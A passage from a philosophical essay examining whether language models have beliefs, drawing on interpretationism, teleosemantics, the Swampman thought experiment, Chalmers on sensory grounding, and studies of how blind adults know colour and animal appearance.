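Cappelen and Dever treat this behaviour as evidence of beliefs, not as what beliefs consist in, so they are not interpretationists. They then reject several proposed reasons why ChatGPT couldn't have beliefs, such as that it has no body or no content of its own. Their argument depends heavily on the first step, from behaviour to beliefs. We also say that a calculator gives the answer to a sum, and few people conclude that it knows arithmetic. Cappelen and Dever can reply that ChatGPT's answers are far more varied and support one another, but then their case for beliefs rests on variety and coherence, as the interpretationists' case does.

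### Agents in a simulated town

A chatbot's behaviour consists almost entirely of replies. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the case for beliefs is stronger for language agents, which combine a language model with a memory and a way of acting. Their main example is a set of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a short description of its job, relationships and goals. As the agent moves around, the program records its observations as sentences in a file. The language model, GPT-3.5, picks out the important sentences, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which the agent can revise as things happen.

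One agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked them what they would like to do there and changed its plans accordingly. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say it would be hard to explain why the agent had these conversations, or why the party gradually took shape, without attributing that goal to the agent. They suggest that the agent's beliefs are the sentences in its memory, because the program uses those sentences to guide what the agent does next.

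Smallville also seems to provide what Davidson thought was missing. Two agents can respond to each other and to the same café, and their observations will change if it closes. The model receives these observations as text, but the text now reports on an object they share. That object exists only in a simulation, though, so triangulating on it would at most give the agents beliefs about Smallville, and wouldn't by itself give the underlying model beliefs about Canberra.

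### Quasi-belief

Many people accept that attributing beliefs to language models helps to predict what they do, but doubt that the beliefs are real. Both they and people who think the beliefs are real can accept what David Chalmers calls quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that the systems we talk to are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Saying that a chatbot quasi-believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia describes how it behaves and leaves open whether it also has a real belief. An interpretationist would say that it does, because on that view believing something is just being interpretable in this way.

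Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the term applies too easily. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about them. Congdon feels that ELIZA differs from a language model in more than degree. Dennett's distinction between stances explains some of this difference. Anyone who knows ELIZA's few rules can predict its replies from the design stance, whereas nobody can predict a language model's answer about Balzac by tracing its billions of weights. But this only shows that the interpretation is more useful in one case than in the other, and Congdon thinks philosophers eventually have to decide whether a quasi-belief is an actual belief.

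### Sixteen answers and one hidden number

Smolin and Wilder tested how useful the interpretation is. If a model has a degree of belief, such as 30 per cent confidence that a patient has kidney disease, that one number should explain its answers to many different questions about the patient.

They used three kinds of case, with 500 of each. In the first, the model read a patient's profile, including age, weight and blood pressure history, and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second came from transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which most players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The third described social-science experiments, and the model predicted which of two conditions had produced the higher average result.

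Smolin and Wilder asked each of nine models for 16 outputs on every case. Three were reports of how likely something was: a numerical probability, a choice among five ranges, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or vote against the player. One decision came without further instructions. The remaining 12 used four levels of risk, each in three framings that should lead a rational agent to the same choice. For example:

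- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent.
- Take a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient.

These are equivalent because a bet that wins *r* points or loses one has a positive expected value when *rp* − (1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 1/(*r* + 1). For *r* = 4, this threshold is 20 per cent.

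To look for a hidden degree of belief, Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case had one number *z* between 0 and 1. The numerical report varied around *z*, and the chance of saying yes to decision *j* rose with it:

logit P(yes to *j*) = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ logit(*z*), where *β*ⱼ > 0 and logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

For instance, a decision with *β* = 3 and *α* = 4.16 has its tipping point at *z* = 0.2. The model would screen a patient 83 per cent of the time at *z* = 0.3 and 8 per cent at *z* = 0.1. The assumption that the chance always rises with *z* matters because a single number could encode almost any behaviour if it could affect each answer arbitrarily.

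Smolin and Wilder fitted the equations on some cases and tested them on others. In the test cases, they estimated *z* from the three reports to predict the decisions, then estimated it from the decisions to predict the reports. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time (guessing would give 50 per cent) and explained roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the outputs. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Allowing two hidden numbers, or a more flexible curve, made hardly any difference.

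They also tested whether the equations could predict decisions in new situations. They fitted the equations on two framings and predicted decisions in the third, then did the same with the three kinds of case, and finally changed both at once. The predictions remained accurate for the most capable models but became significantly worse for the others. Weaker models also responded to the framing itself, and often needed a higher probability to take a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was worded differently. In the best models, the numerical report alone had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

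Smolin and Wilder also examined how a model's degree of belief changes as it reasons. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases per subject. For each case they sampled five separate passages of reasoning and asked for a probability five times after each passage, which made 750 answers per model and subject. About half of the variation in the answers to the same case depended on which passage the model had written. In a larger version with all 16 outputs, answers given after one passage usually predicted other answers after that passage better than they predicted answers after a different passage. A model might therefore reason its way to suspecting a player on one occasion and trusting her on another. This leaves open whether such beliefs belong to the network or to a character it plays.

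These results are good evidence that capable models are more coherent than the usual examples of contradictory chatbots suggest. As Smolin and Wilder acknowledge, they don't establish that the models have beliefs. A simple formula that calculated a patient's risk and applied the right thresholds would pass the kidney-disease test, and most people would say that the formula has no beliefs. The formula couldn't play Werewolf, so passing in all three areas is more impressive than passing in one. But an interpretationist would also have to show that we couldn't predict the models equally well by treating them as a set of such formulas.

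The experiment also doesn't settle what the hidden number is about. Smolin and Wilder interpret *z* as the model's confidence that the patient has kidney disease because the questions were about whether the patient has it. But the answers could be exactly the same if *z* were the model's confidence that a doctor would diagnose such a patient with the disease. The cases were all single decisions about yes-or-no questions, with the relevant details in the prompt, so they provide little evidence about lasting beliefs, such as the belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Smolin and Wilder also didn't compare text-only models with models trained on images.

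### Block's look-up machine

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that would behave as if it had beliefs, though nothing inside it resembled thought. Its programmers would write down and store every sensible typed conversation that could fit into an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the person replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. The machine would converse as sensibly as its programmers, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster.

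Dennett's test seems to count this machine as a believer, because the only practical way to predict its replies is to ask what a sensible person would say. An interpretationist can point out that nobody could build it. If a conversation had only 100 words, with ten sensible choices for each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations to store, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Good conversation is therefore strong evidence that a machine isn't looking up its replies. But Block was objecting to a claim about what belief is, which has to be true of possible machines as well as actual ones.

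A better reply is to give up the pure version of interpretationism. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention a supplemented version, on which being interpretable is enough for belief only if certain background conditions also hold. One condition could be that the system doesn't store its replies ready-made. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, explains why some mental concepts seem to include such conditions. People with aphantasia report no mental imagery, yet many can do tasks that others solve by rotating an object in the mind's eye. We don't conclude from their success that they must have imagery, since our concept of imagery includes how a person does the task. Shevlin thinks belief depends much less on such details, but Block's machine suggests it depends on them to some extent.

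Language models aren't look-up machines like Block's, since even 10¹¹ weights couldn't store 10¹⁰⁰ conversations. Block's example therefore gives no direct reason to deny that language models have beliefs. But it does make their internal workings relevant to whether they have them, which pure interpretationism was supposed to avoid.

### Shanahan on checking against the world

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagines Alice wanting to know which country lies south of Rwanda. Her friend Bob says he thinks it's Burundi, and so does a simple chatbot. Bob could check by looking at a map, asking someone who knows, or going there, but the chatbot can't do any of these. Shanahan argues that nothing can have beliefs about our world unless it can update them in light of evidence from it, because that ability is part of being able to distinguish truth from falsehood.

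He distinguishes the chatbot from the language model inside it, which he says only predicts sequences of words. Knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" isn't knowing a fact about anything, and he thinks knowing that "Burundi" is the likely next word is likewise different from knowing where Burundi is. This shows that predicting a word is different from knowing a fact, but not that a model that predicts words can't also know facts.

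His point about evidence is more persuasive, though it is too strong if it requires a believer to be able to check every belief. A prisoner alone in a cell can't find out whether Burundi still exists, but she believes it does, and she would respond to evidence if she got any. A text-only chatbot also responds to some evidence, since it will often change its answer when a user pastes in a news report, but it depends entirely on the user to supply it. Shanahan considers a system that regularly consults a website such as Wikipedia, and agrees that the intentional stance is more compelling there. He stresses, though, that the system would still be very unlike a person who shares a world with other speakers.

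Shanahan was writing before agents that search the web and run code became common. Such agents get evidence that no user supplied, so his objection is strongest against the pure text-only case and weaker against many of the systems people now use.

### Many beliefs and one desire

Frankish accepts that chatbots have beliefs, perhaps millions of them, but thinks they have only one basic desire. Interpretationists attribute desires on the basis of a system's needs. People need to cooperate, so they want to inform, warn and persuade one another. A chatbot has no needs that these acts would serve. Frankish therefore suggests that it wants only to play what he calls the chat game, in which each move is a reply that suits the conversation by human standards. On this view, when ChatGPT wrote that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, it was making a good move in the game, as a chess program does when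 it takes a bishop, rather than telling Frankish something.

The chatbot's beliefs may be about Balzac, or it may believe only that "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is a good sentence to use in certain replies. Frankish suspects that the two interpretations would predict the same behaviour. If they do, he regards them as two ways of describing one pattern. An interpretationist would then have no reason either to deny or to insist that a text-only model has beliefs about the world. Causal theorists and teleosemanticists would find this less satisfying, since they expect a fact about the model to settle whether its beliefs are about the world or about text.

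The two interpretations are easier to separate when a system does more than reply. Suppose an agent books a flight for someone who wants to visit the place where Balzac was married. A belief about where he was married explains the booking directly, whereas a belief about which sentences make good replies explains it only if we add a reason why the agent uses those sentences to choose flights. Frankish himself says that we credit people with richer desires because their speech fits into a large pattern of other behaviour. By the same reasoning, an agent that spends hours repairing a program might want the program to work, in addition to wanting to play the chat game. One could still doubt this because the agent has no needs, but that doubt does not depend on how well the richer desire predicts the agent's behaviour.

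### Mallory on make-believe

Mallory thinks that when we treat chatbots as speakers, we are usually playing a game of make-believe. He starts from the view that chatbots' outputs have no literal meaning, for reasons similar to those of Hattiangadi and Schoubye. Yet people who chat with them aren't generally deluded. ELIZA's creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program alone. Mallory doubts that she thought she had met a new form of life, since she might then have worried about switching it off at night. He thinks she was probably like someone who cries at a play and doesn't want a colleague watching.

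We can still learn from such a game. People talk of asking a calculator a question and trusting its answer, and they learn the sum because its outputs reliably match the arithmetic. Mallory thinks someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso learns in a similar way that it is Ouagadougou. Like Chalmers's quasi-belief, his proposal separates what is useful to say from what is literally true, but it is more sceptical because Mallory denies that the chatbot means anything. He limits this claim to the chatbots of 2023 and doesn't deny that the networks behind them have internal representations.

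Shevlin raises two problems for the related view that chatbots merely play roles. Users find it hard to keep up the pretence with companion chatbots designed to seem like real partners. More importantly, a character in a play is predictable because an actor or writer with a mind of their own decides what the character will do. If nothing behind a chatbot has beliefs, we need another explanation of why treating it as a believer works so well. Lederman and Mahowald similarly think that those who deny that language models have attitudes need an equally powerful explanation of what the models do, including how they introduce new names.

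A sceptic can answer that the minds are those of the people who wrote the training text. Shevlin compares this to a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a drawing or a story after seeing only a fragment of what came before. The result can make sense although nobody planned it. He thinks the comparison fits base models, which drift from one voice to another, better than chatbots that developers have trained to keep a stable character. The people who wrote the training text also never considered where Sally should travel to see the site of Balzac's wedding. Something in the chatbot had to combine what they wrote into an answer, even if it was nothing like a human belief.

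## Whether content depends on a system's past or on its present organisation

An interpretationist can work out what a chatbot believes from its behaviour without asking how it came to behave that way, whereas a teleosemanticist thinks the history behind that behaviour gives the chatbot's states their content. Everything we ordinarily credit with beliefs has both a past and a present organisation, so it is hard to tell which matters. Philosophers have therefore imagined a creature organised like a thinking person but with no past.

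### A man made by lightning

Davidson gave the best-known version of the thought experiment in his 1987 essay "Knowing One's Own Mind". Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy there, and nobody can tell it from Davidson.

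Davidson thought that Swampman has no thoughts and means nothing by the sounds he makes. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends because he has never met them, and he didn't learn the word "house" in circumstances that could have given it a meaning. Davidson compared thoughts to sunburn. Two people's skin could be in exactly the same condition, but only one of them is sunburned if the sun caused only one of the burns. He allowed that accidental or artificial things could think, but Swampman would first need time to build up a causal history with the things he talks about.

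It is easy to accept that Swampman can't remember Davidson's childhood, since Swampman had no childhood, but much harder to accept that he doesn't even believe there is a tree in front of him.

Davidson's verdict also fits badly with his own account of how we interpret a stranger. According to *Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson*, Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig pointed out that an interpreter needs to know only the stranger's present surroundings and how he is disposed to respond to them. An interpreter could therefore understand Swampman on his first day. Lepore and Ludwig would keep the account of interpretation and drop the verdict on Swampman. Davidson apparently came to regret the example.

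### Accepting that Swampman has no beliefs

Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, quotes her 1984 claim that a double like Swampman would have "no ideas, no beliefs, no intentions", because its evolutionary history would be wrong. As Shea explains her defence, human beings form a kind because they share ancestors, which is why we can expect what is true of some people to be true of others. The same generalisations could hold for Swampman only by accident. Shea replies that some of them would hold for a reason, since Swampman would fall if he stepped off a cliff, as anyone would, and gravity doesn't depend on ancestry. Millikan still has to show that having beliefs depends on ancestry, as belonging to a species does.

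Another defence compares theories of content to chemistry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, just as the XYZ on Putnam's Twin Earth only seems to be water, Swampman might seem to have beliefs but lack the hidden nature that real beliefs share. If so, our intuitions about him can't refute a historical theory, though they don't support one either. The defence works only if we already have good reason to think that the hidden nature of belief lies in its history.

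Dretske tried to weaken the intuition itself. He imagined a storm in a junkyard that happens to assemble a replica of his old Tercel, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of petrol in the tank. The gauge hasn't failed to do anything, because nobody built it to measure anything, yet we are tempted to say that it is broken.

People who accept this about the car may still resist it about Swampman, because he might be conscious. If experience depends only on the present state of the body, Swampman has an experience of red whenever Davidson would have had one. It then seems to him that something is red, and that already looks like a state with content. Dretske answered that experience depends on history too, so Swampman has no experiences. This is hard to accept in a theory of human minds. It matters less for language models, unless we have independent reason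 to think they are conscious.

### Shea's swamp machines

Shea agrees that a system needs a history, but thinks a short one can be enough. He imagines two machines that come into being by chance. One, Catcher, reliably catches moving objects. The other, Misser, reliably puts its hand slightly too far out, so objects glance off the edge. If content depended only on what a machine reliably does, a miss would count as a success for Misser and a lucky catch as a failure.

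Suppose a further accident changes Catcher's workings so that it behaves like Misser. We could say that it now misjudges where objects are going, or that it correctly guides its hand to a new target. Its present workings don't favour either description. But if Catcher had fine-tuned its movements with feedback from earlier catches before the accident, catching would have become its task, and the altered machine would be making a mistake.

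On Shea's theory, a swamp system has no content when it first appears but acquires some soon after it starts to learn from its surroundings. Standard teleosemantics implies that a creature without ancestors would lack content even after a long life of learning, which Shea finds harder to accept. He limits his claim to simple systems, such as those that control reaching. A swamp human might represent things from the start, he says, because it is more sophisticated or because it is conscious. His theory therefore doesn't imply that Swampman has no beliefs.

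### Demski's two kinds of optimisation

Demski's version of teleosemantics ties a symbol's meaning to what the symbol has been optimised to reflect. He was willing to grant Swampman meaningful thoughts because we can explain those thoughts well by treating them as optimised for accuracy, just as we can explain a grandmaster's moves by her desire to win. James Diacoumis objected that nothing had actually optimised the thoughts. Demski (2025) replied in *Teleosemantics & Swampman* by distinguishing two senses of "optimised". A thing is historically optimised if some past process optimised it. It is structurally optimised if we can predict its features well by supposing that they serve a purpose, whatever really produced them.

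Swampman's thoughts are optimised only in the structural sense, and that sense counts too many things as meaningful. Atoms of gas are constantly rearranging themselves all over the universe, and somewhere they will briefly spell out "1+1=2". Demski accepts that this accident would mean something on the structural reading. He leaves open whether to prefer the structural or the historical reading, and adds that even on the historical one Swampman's thoughts would quickly gain content, because his brain would start correcting them as soon as he looked around.

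Diacoumis thinks we can attribute content to Swampman but not to the gas. Swampman has mechanisms that produce internal states and others that use them, whereas nothing produces or uses the pattern in the gas. On this view, content depends on the role a state plays now. Conceptual role theorists can say the same. When Swampman sees rain, he enters a state that sends him to look for an umbrella, as Davidson's belief would have done, so he believes that it is raining. Interpretationists reach this verdict more directly, since beliefs explain Swampman's behaviour as easily as they explained Davidson's.

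### The same network with three pasts

Swampman has a close counterpart among language models. The same set of weights could have come about in different ways:

- A developer trained the network on human text and then on people's ratings of its answers.
- Someone copied the weights from that trained network.
- A fault filled a computer's memory with random digits, and they happened to be the same weights.

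The last case is possible but extremely unlikely. For a network with 10¹¹ weights of 16 bits each, the chance is one in a number with about 480 billion digits. It is still easier to imagine than Swampman in one respect. *Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* argues that Swampman would be hopelessly disoriented, because his brain would encode where Davidson had been standing, not where he himself is. A network would not have this problem, because its weights don't encode where its hardware is.

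All three networks give "Canberra" as the capital of Australia. Suppose the trained network's state is about the city, as each account allows under certain conditions. The table shows what each account then implies about the other two networks.

| What content depends on | The trained network | The copy | The chance network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information picked up in learning (Dretske) | Yes, if text connects it reliably enough to the city | Yes, because its weights depend on the same text | No, because its match with the facts is an accident |
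| Present causal dependence (Fodor) | Yes, if the state depends on the world and not just on text | Yes, because the same dependence holds | Yes, because the same dependence holds |
| Selection for a function (teleosemantics) | Yes, if training favoured the state for tracking the city | Yes, because copying passes functions on | No, because nothing selected the state |
| A chain of speakers (externalism about reference) | Yes, because it got the name from people who used it for the city | Yes, because copying extends the chain | No, unless a user supplies the name |
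| Connections among states (narrow conceptual role) | Yes, because the state has the right connections | Yes, because the connections are the same | Yes, because the connections are the same |
| Success in explaining behaviour (interpretationism) | Yes, because the belief explains its answers | Yes, because the answers are the same | Yes, because the answers are the same |

Fodor's theory is causal, but surprisingly, a system's past makes no difference to content on his account, because his third condition requires the dependence to hold now. (His theory doesn't apply directly to names, so "capital city" would be a better example than "Canberra".) Davidson isn't in the table because he would probably have denied that any of the three networks has thoughts, since none has had direct contact with things outside text.

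The chance network's position could change once people start to use it. A user who asks it about Canberra is using a name that already refers to the city, and the network's reply may simply continue her use of the name. But nothing the network has stored under that name came from the city. On Shea's theory, answering questions wouldn't be enough to give its states content, because its weights no longer change. Shea allows a system to acquire functions by helping itself to persist, but only if it is an organism. For its states to have content, the network would need further training, or someone would have to adopt it for a purpose.

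### Why a copy keeps its past

Whether a copy keeps the original's content matters most in practice, because the models people use are copies. A developer saves the trained weights and loads them onto many machines. If copying erased content, no deployed model would have any, even if training had produced it.

According to causal theories, copying preserves content because the copy's answers still depend on the world. If Australia's parliament had stayed in Melbourne, the trained network and its copy would both now answer "Melbourne". The chance network would still have answered "Canberra", because nothing about Australia affected its weights.

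Functions survive copying for a similar reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Karen Neander and Alex Rosenberg that an organ has its function because it belongs to a lineage, linked by whatever mechanism is responsible for inheritance. On this view, a young frog's visual system has its function before the frog has caught a fly. Copying a file is a more exact form of inheritance than reproduction. The encyclopedia also specifies that no machine copied Swampman from Davidson. This matters because a copy of Davidson would at least have got its organisation from someone with the right past.

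Shea's theory needs a small extension to cover newly loaded copies of a trained network. He counts the effects of learning on a system's own dispositions, and a new copy hasn't learned anything. We could treat the trained network and its copies as one system, which is natural when only a list of numbers passes between them. Or we could say that developers carry out a kind of selection when they keep and copy a network because it answers well.

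The second option has an odd result. If a company found the chance network, liked its answers and copied it a thousand times, the copies would exist because the first network answered well. Their states could therefore have functions, and perhaps content, that the original's states lacked.

### The cost of each answer

If content depends on a system's past, two systems can behave identically even though only one of them has beliefs. The trained network and the chance network both answer "Canberra" when asked where Australia's parliament is, and both correct a user who then suggests Sydney. It seems arbitrary to explain the first network's answers by a belief but not the second's.

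Fodor and others argued that science classifies things by what they can cause, and that Swampman's states can cause whatever Davidson's could. The reply from biology is that a diseased kidney is still a kidney even when it can no longer do what kidneys do. This example shows that some useful categories are historical, but it doesn't show that belief is one of them.

A better reply is that a system's past explains something that its present organisation does not. Each network's weights explain how it produces its answers. The trained network's weights also fit the facts about Australia because people who knew those facts wrote the text it was trained on. There is no such explanation for why the chance network's weights fit them.

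If content depends only on present organisation, it is hard to say why the chance network's state is about Canberra. A duplicate of the Earth, like Putnam's Twin Earth, would have its own Canberra. If the chance network formed in space halfway between the two planets, its states would fit both cities equally well. Lewis's preference for natural properties doesn't help, because neither city is a more natural candidate than the other. The trained network doesn't raise this problem, because only one of the cities affected its weights.

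One possible answer is synchronic externalism, Lepore and Ludwig's name for the view that content depends on the current environment and a system's dispositions to respond to it. On this view, if the chance network landed on Earth and people there began to use it, its states would be about our Canberra. But if we shipped the trained network to the other planet, everything it had learned from Australian writers would turn into beliefs about a city those writers had never heard of. That is hard to believe, because if someone carried you to the duplicate planet in your sleep, your beliefs about your home wouldn't switch to your double's home when you woke up.

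### How one could decide

No probe or intervention can settle this, because the three networks have the same weights and would give the same results. Similarly, a dermatologist who could examine only the skin could not tell Davidson's sunburn from a burn with another cause. A developer's records might show which past a network had, but not whether its past matters to what it believes. Intuitions are of little help either, since they favour both Swampman's having beliefs and the traveller's keeping hers.

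Shea argues that content depends partly on a system's past, because this notion of content explains more about the systems that actually exist. In nature, he says, three things tend to occur together: a system reliably achieves some outcome, its internal states match the relevant parts of the world, and achieving that outcome in the past helped to preserve or shape the system. Because they occur together for a reason, a notion of content that includes all three supports more predictions than one that leaves out the past.

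This argument applies fairly well to language models. In principle, a network's weights determine how it will respond to any prompt, whatever its past. But nobody can predict its answers by inspecting billions of weights, whereas someone who knows that training rewarded true answers about the capitals of a hundred countries has some reason to expect a true answer about another country's capital. Still, a network's history isn't enough for belief. If training had given a network a state that tracked Australia's capital, but that state no longer affected anything the network did, it would be strange to call the state a belief.

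A state's present role could therefore make it the same kind of state as a belief, while its history determines which city it is about. The chance network would then have a state that works like a belief about a capital city, but there would be no fact about which planet's Canberra the state was about until the network had some contact with one planet or the other.

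## How much of the world can be learned from words alone

A model trained on human text has a history that links it to Canberra, but that history includes nothing like seeing the city or walking through it. Empiricist philosophers have long held that thought requires sensory experience. Thomas Aquinas wrote that everything in the intellect was first in the senses, and David Hume traced all simple ideas to sense impressions. Harnad's requirement that basic words rest on perception belongs to the same tradition. If every possible thinker must meet this requirement, a text-only model has no beliefs, whatever its history.

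### A thinker that has never sensed anything

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, puts the empiricist argument against language models like this:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

Chalmers rejects the second premise, which he takes to mean that anyone who thinks at a given time must have been able to sense then or earlier. A person who loses all her senses and goes on thinking is therefore no counterexample. He also counts anything that involves outside input, sensory experience, or picture-like representation as sensing. This makes the premise as easy as possible to defend, because only a being that thinks without any of the three would refute it.

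Chalmers calls a being that can think but not sense a pure thinker. The Persian philosopher Avicenna came close to describing one in the 11th century, when he imagined a man who comes into existence fully grown, floating in empty air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought this man would still affirm that he exists. But the floating man has senses he isn't using, so Chalmers imagines an AI system that has no inputs and proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

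1. We can conceive of a pure thinker that does arithmetic.
2. What we can conceive of is possible, unless we find a specific reason to think otherwise.
3. No current theory of thought or concepts provides such a reason.
4. So pure thinkers are possible, and thought does not require senses.

A reason to doubt that a system trained only on text could have concepts would most likely come from the view that perception supplies the material of every concept. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz have defended this view for human beings. On this view, even someone's concept of two might draw on memories of seeing and handling pairs of things. Chalmers replies that the evidence favours a weaker claim, that some concepts are sensory but mathematical ones mostly aren't. Even if every human concept turned out to be sensory, that wouldn't show that an AI's concepts must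 be too. Barsalou allows that AI systems might have concepts of another kind.

One can object, as with Swampman, that thought has a hidden nature and that a pure thinker would do something that only resembles thinking. Chalmers answers that if something in a system did everything that thinking does, the system would be on a par with us in most ways that matter. His answer may be too quick, but his opponents still have to explain what the senses contribute to a proof about prime numbers.

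Thoughts about a particular city such as Canberra are a much easier case for an empiricist than thoughts about arithmetic, which are the hardest. Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker, which has no senses, could have only limited thoughts. It could think about itself, about causes and laws, and about whatever is causing its thoughts. It couldn't have an ordinary concept of water or of Barack Obama, because it would have no connection to either. At best it could think of Obama as the person with certain characteristics.

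A language model receives text, so Chalmers also imagines a pure thinker that can converse. If it reads that Obama comes from Hawaii and was president from 2009, it can start to think about Obama, much as people do when they read about someone in a newspaper. It could presumably form beliefs about Canberra in the same way, though it might not fully grasp all of them. Chalmers suspects that part of our concept of space comes from perceiving it, so a thinker without perception might understand "Canberra is south-west of Sydney" only as a relation with certain mathematical properties.

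Chalmers claims only that this argument fails to show that language models don't think. How much a thinker can learn about visible things from language is an empirical question, and the best human evidence comes from people blind from birth.

### Furry hippos and scaly sharks

John Locke argued in the 17th century that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. A blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might repeat the word "yellow" and suppose that it referred to the flowers' texture.

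*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Participants sorted cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers counted how many people in each group had put the two together, and correlated the two groups' counts. A correlation of 1 means the groups ranked the pairs in the same order, and 0 means their rankings were unrelated.

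The researchers also measured how easily the sighted participants could describe their piles. The index is roughly the chance that two randomly picked descriptions use the same word.

| Sorted by | Ease of description | Correlation between blind and sighted groups |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Blind and sighted people agreed least about the colour of animals, although colour was the easiest feature to describe. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people don't learn what animals look like mainly by remembering descriptions, but mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. A person who knows that robins are birds can infer that they have feathers and wings. Colour is harder to infer, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white and have little else in common.

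The mistakes fit this explanation. Most land mammals have fur, and half of the blind participants said that hippos do, while 30 per cent said that elephants do. Nearly all the sighted participants said that both have bare skin. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differs most in shape from the other two, most sighted participants chose the parrot, while most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference worked better than sight in one case, that of sharks, whose scales are too fine to see easily. Of the blind participants, 55 per cent said that sharks have scales, compared with 20 per cent of the sighted.

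A blind person who says that hippos have fur has a false belief about hippos. Nobody would conclude from her mistake that she was thinking about some other animal, or only about the word "hippo". So a person can have beliefs about how something looks without ever having seen it, and those beliefs can be wrong and still be about that thing.

Blind participants knew less about the finer distinctions. Most people in both groups judged elephants bigger than rhinos, including 15 of the 20 blind participants and 19 of the 20 sighted ones. But when they ranked 13 animals by size, the blind participants' rankings agreed with those of a separate sighted group 50 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the sighted participants' rankings.

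The low agreement on colour has other possible explanations. Locke thought that a blind person could learn shapes from a description because she already knows shapes by touch, and Kim and colleagues couldn't rule this out. People may also seldom mention what colour animals are. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, argued that the language of sighted people gives blind people little help in learning the typical colours of animals. If so, a language model has an advantage, because it is trained on encyclopedias and children's books as well as conversation.

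### Why two bananas are the same colour

In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) tested whether people knew the colours of common objects and whether they understood why some kinds of object have a consistent colour, again with 20 blind and 20 sighted participants. The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs are red. But both groups judged that two bananas or two stop signs are more likely to share a colour than two cars. They also gave similar explanations, saying that a banana's colour comes from its nature and a stop sign's from its purpose, while a car can be whatever colour its buyer likes.

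Participants made the same kind of judgement about things they had never heard of. The Brighter Side's *Blind people can’t see color but understand it the same way* gives two examples, a spiky green gem the size of a hand and a triangular yellow gadget the size of a thumb. Participants judged how likely another such gem or gadget was to be the same colour. The blind participants answered as sighted people did, and they couldn't have memorised the answers.

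Locke's blind man, who thinks "yellow" names a texture, would do badly on this test. The participants treated colour as a property that depends on what a thing is and what people use it for. Conceptual role theorists would say that even participants who don't know what colour a banana is have much of the concept of colour.

### What blind people have and a model lacks

These studies show that people can have beliefs about visible things without sight, but they don't show that thought is possible without any senses at all. A participant who has never seen a cat can stroke one, hear it and feel its weight on her lap. Harnad could accept all the results and say that blind people ground their basic words in touch, hearing and smell.

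Some evidence suggests that these other senses affect what blind people know. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that blind people share substantial knowledge with sighted people but differ in details that reflect their own experience. When asked to express words using only silent gestures, blind people gestured as often as sighted people for objects that can be handled, but less for animals and for objects too large or fixed to handle.

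Blind people may also start with more than a language model does. According to *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, the brains of people born blind still have networks specialised for living things. If evolution prepared these networks, some of what blind people seem to learn from language may depend on an innate readiness to learn about animals, which an untrained language model lacks.

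Language models, however, are trained on far more text than a person could read. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 20,000 years to read. A model might extract from all that text what a blind person infers from much less language, so its dependence on text could matter less than the comparison with people suggests. Researchers have to test models directly to find out whether it does.

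### The arrangement of colours in text

In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues tested whether language models trained only on text had learned how colours are related. They compared the distances between the models' vectors for colour words with the distances between the colours in a standard colour space, where distance matches how different two colours look to people. The two arrangements corresponded significantly. The match was better for warm colours such as red and orange than for cool ones such as blue and green. The researchers linked this gap partly to differences in how people use the words.

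Similarly, Chalmers cites later studies by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues suggesting that a model trained on text arranges colours and spatial directions in almost the same way as a model trained on images.

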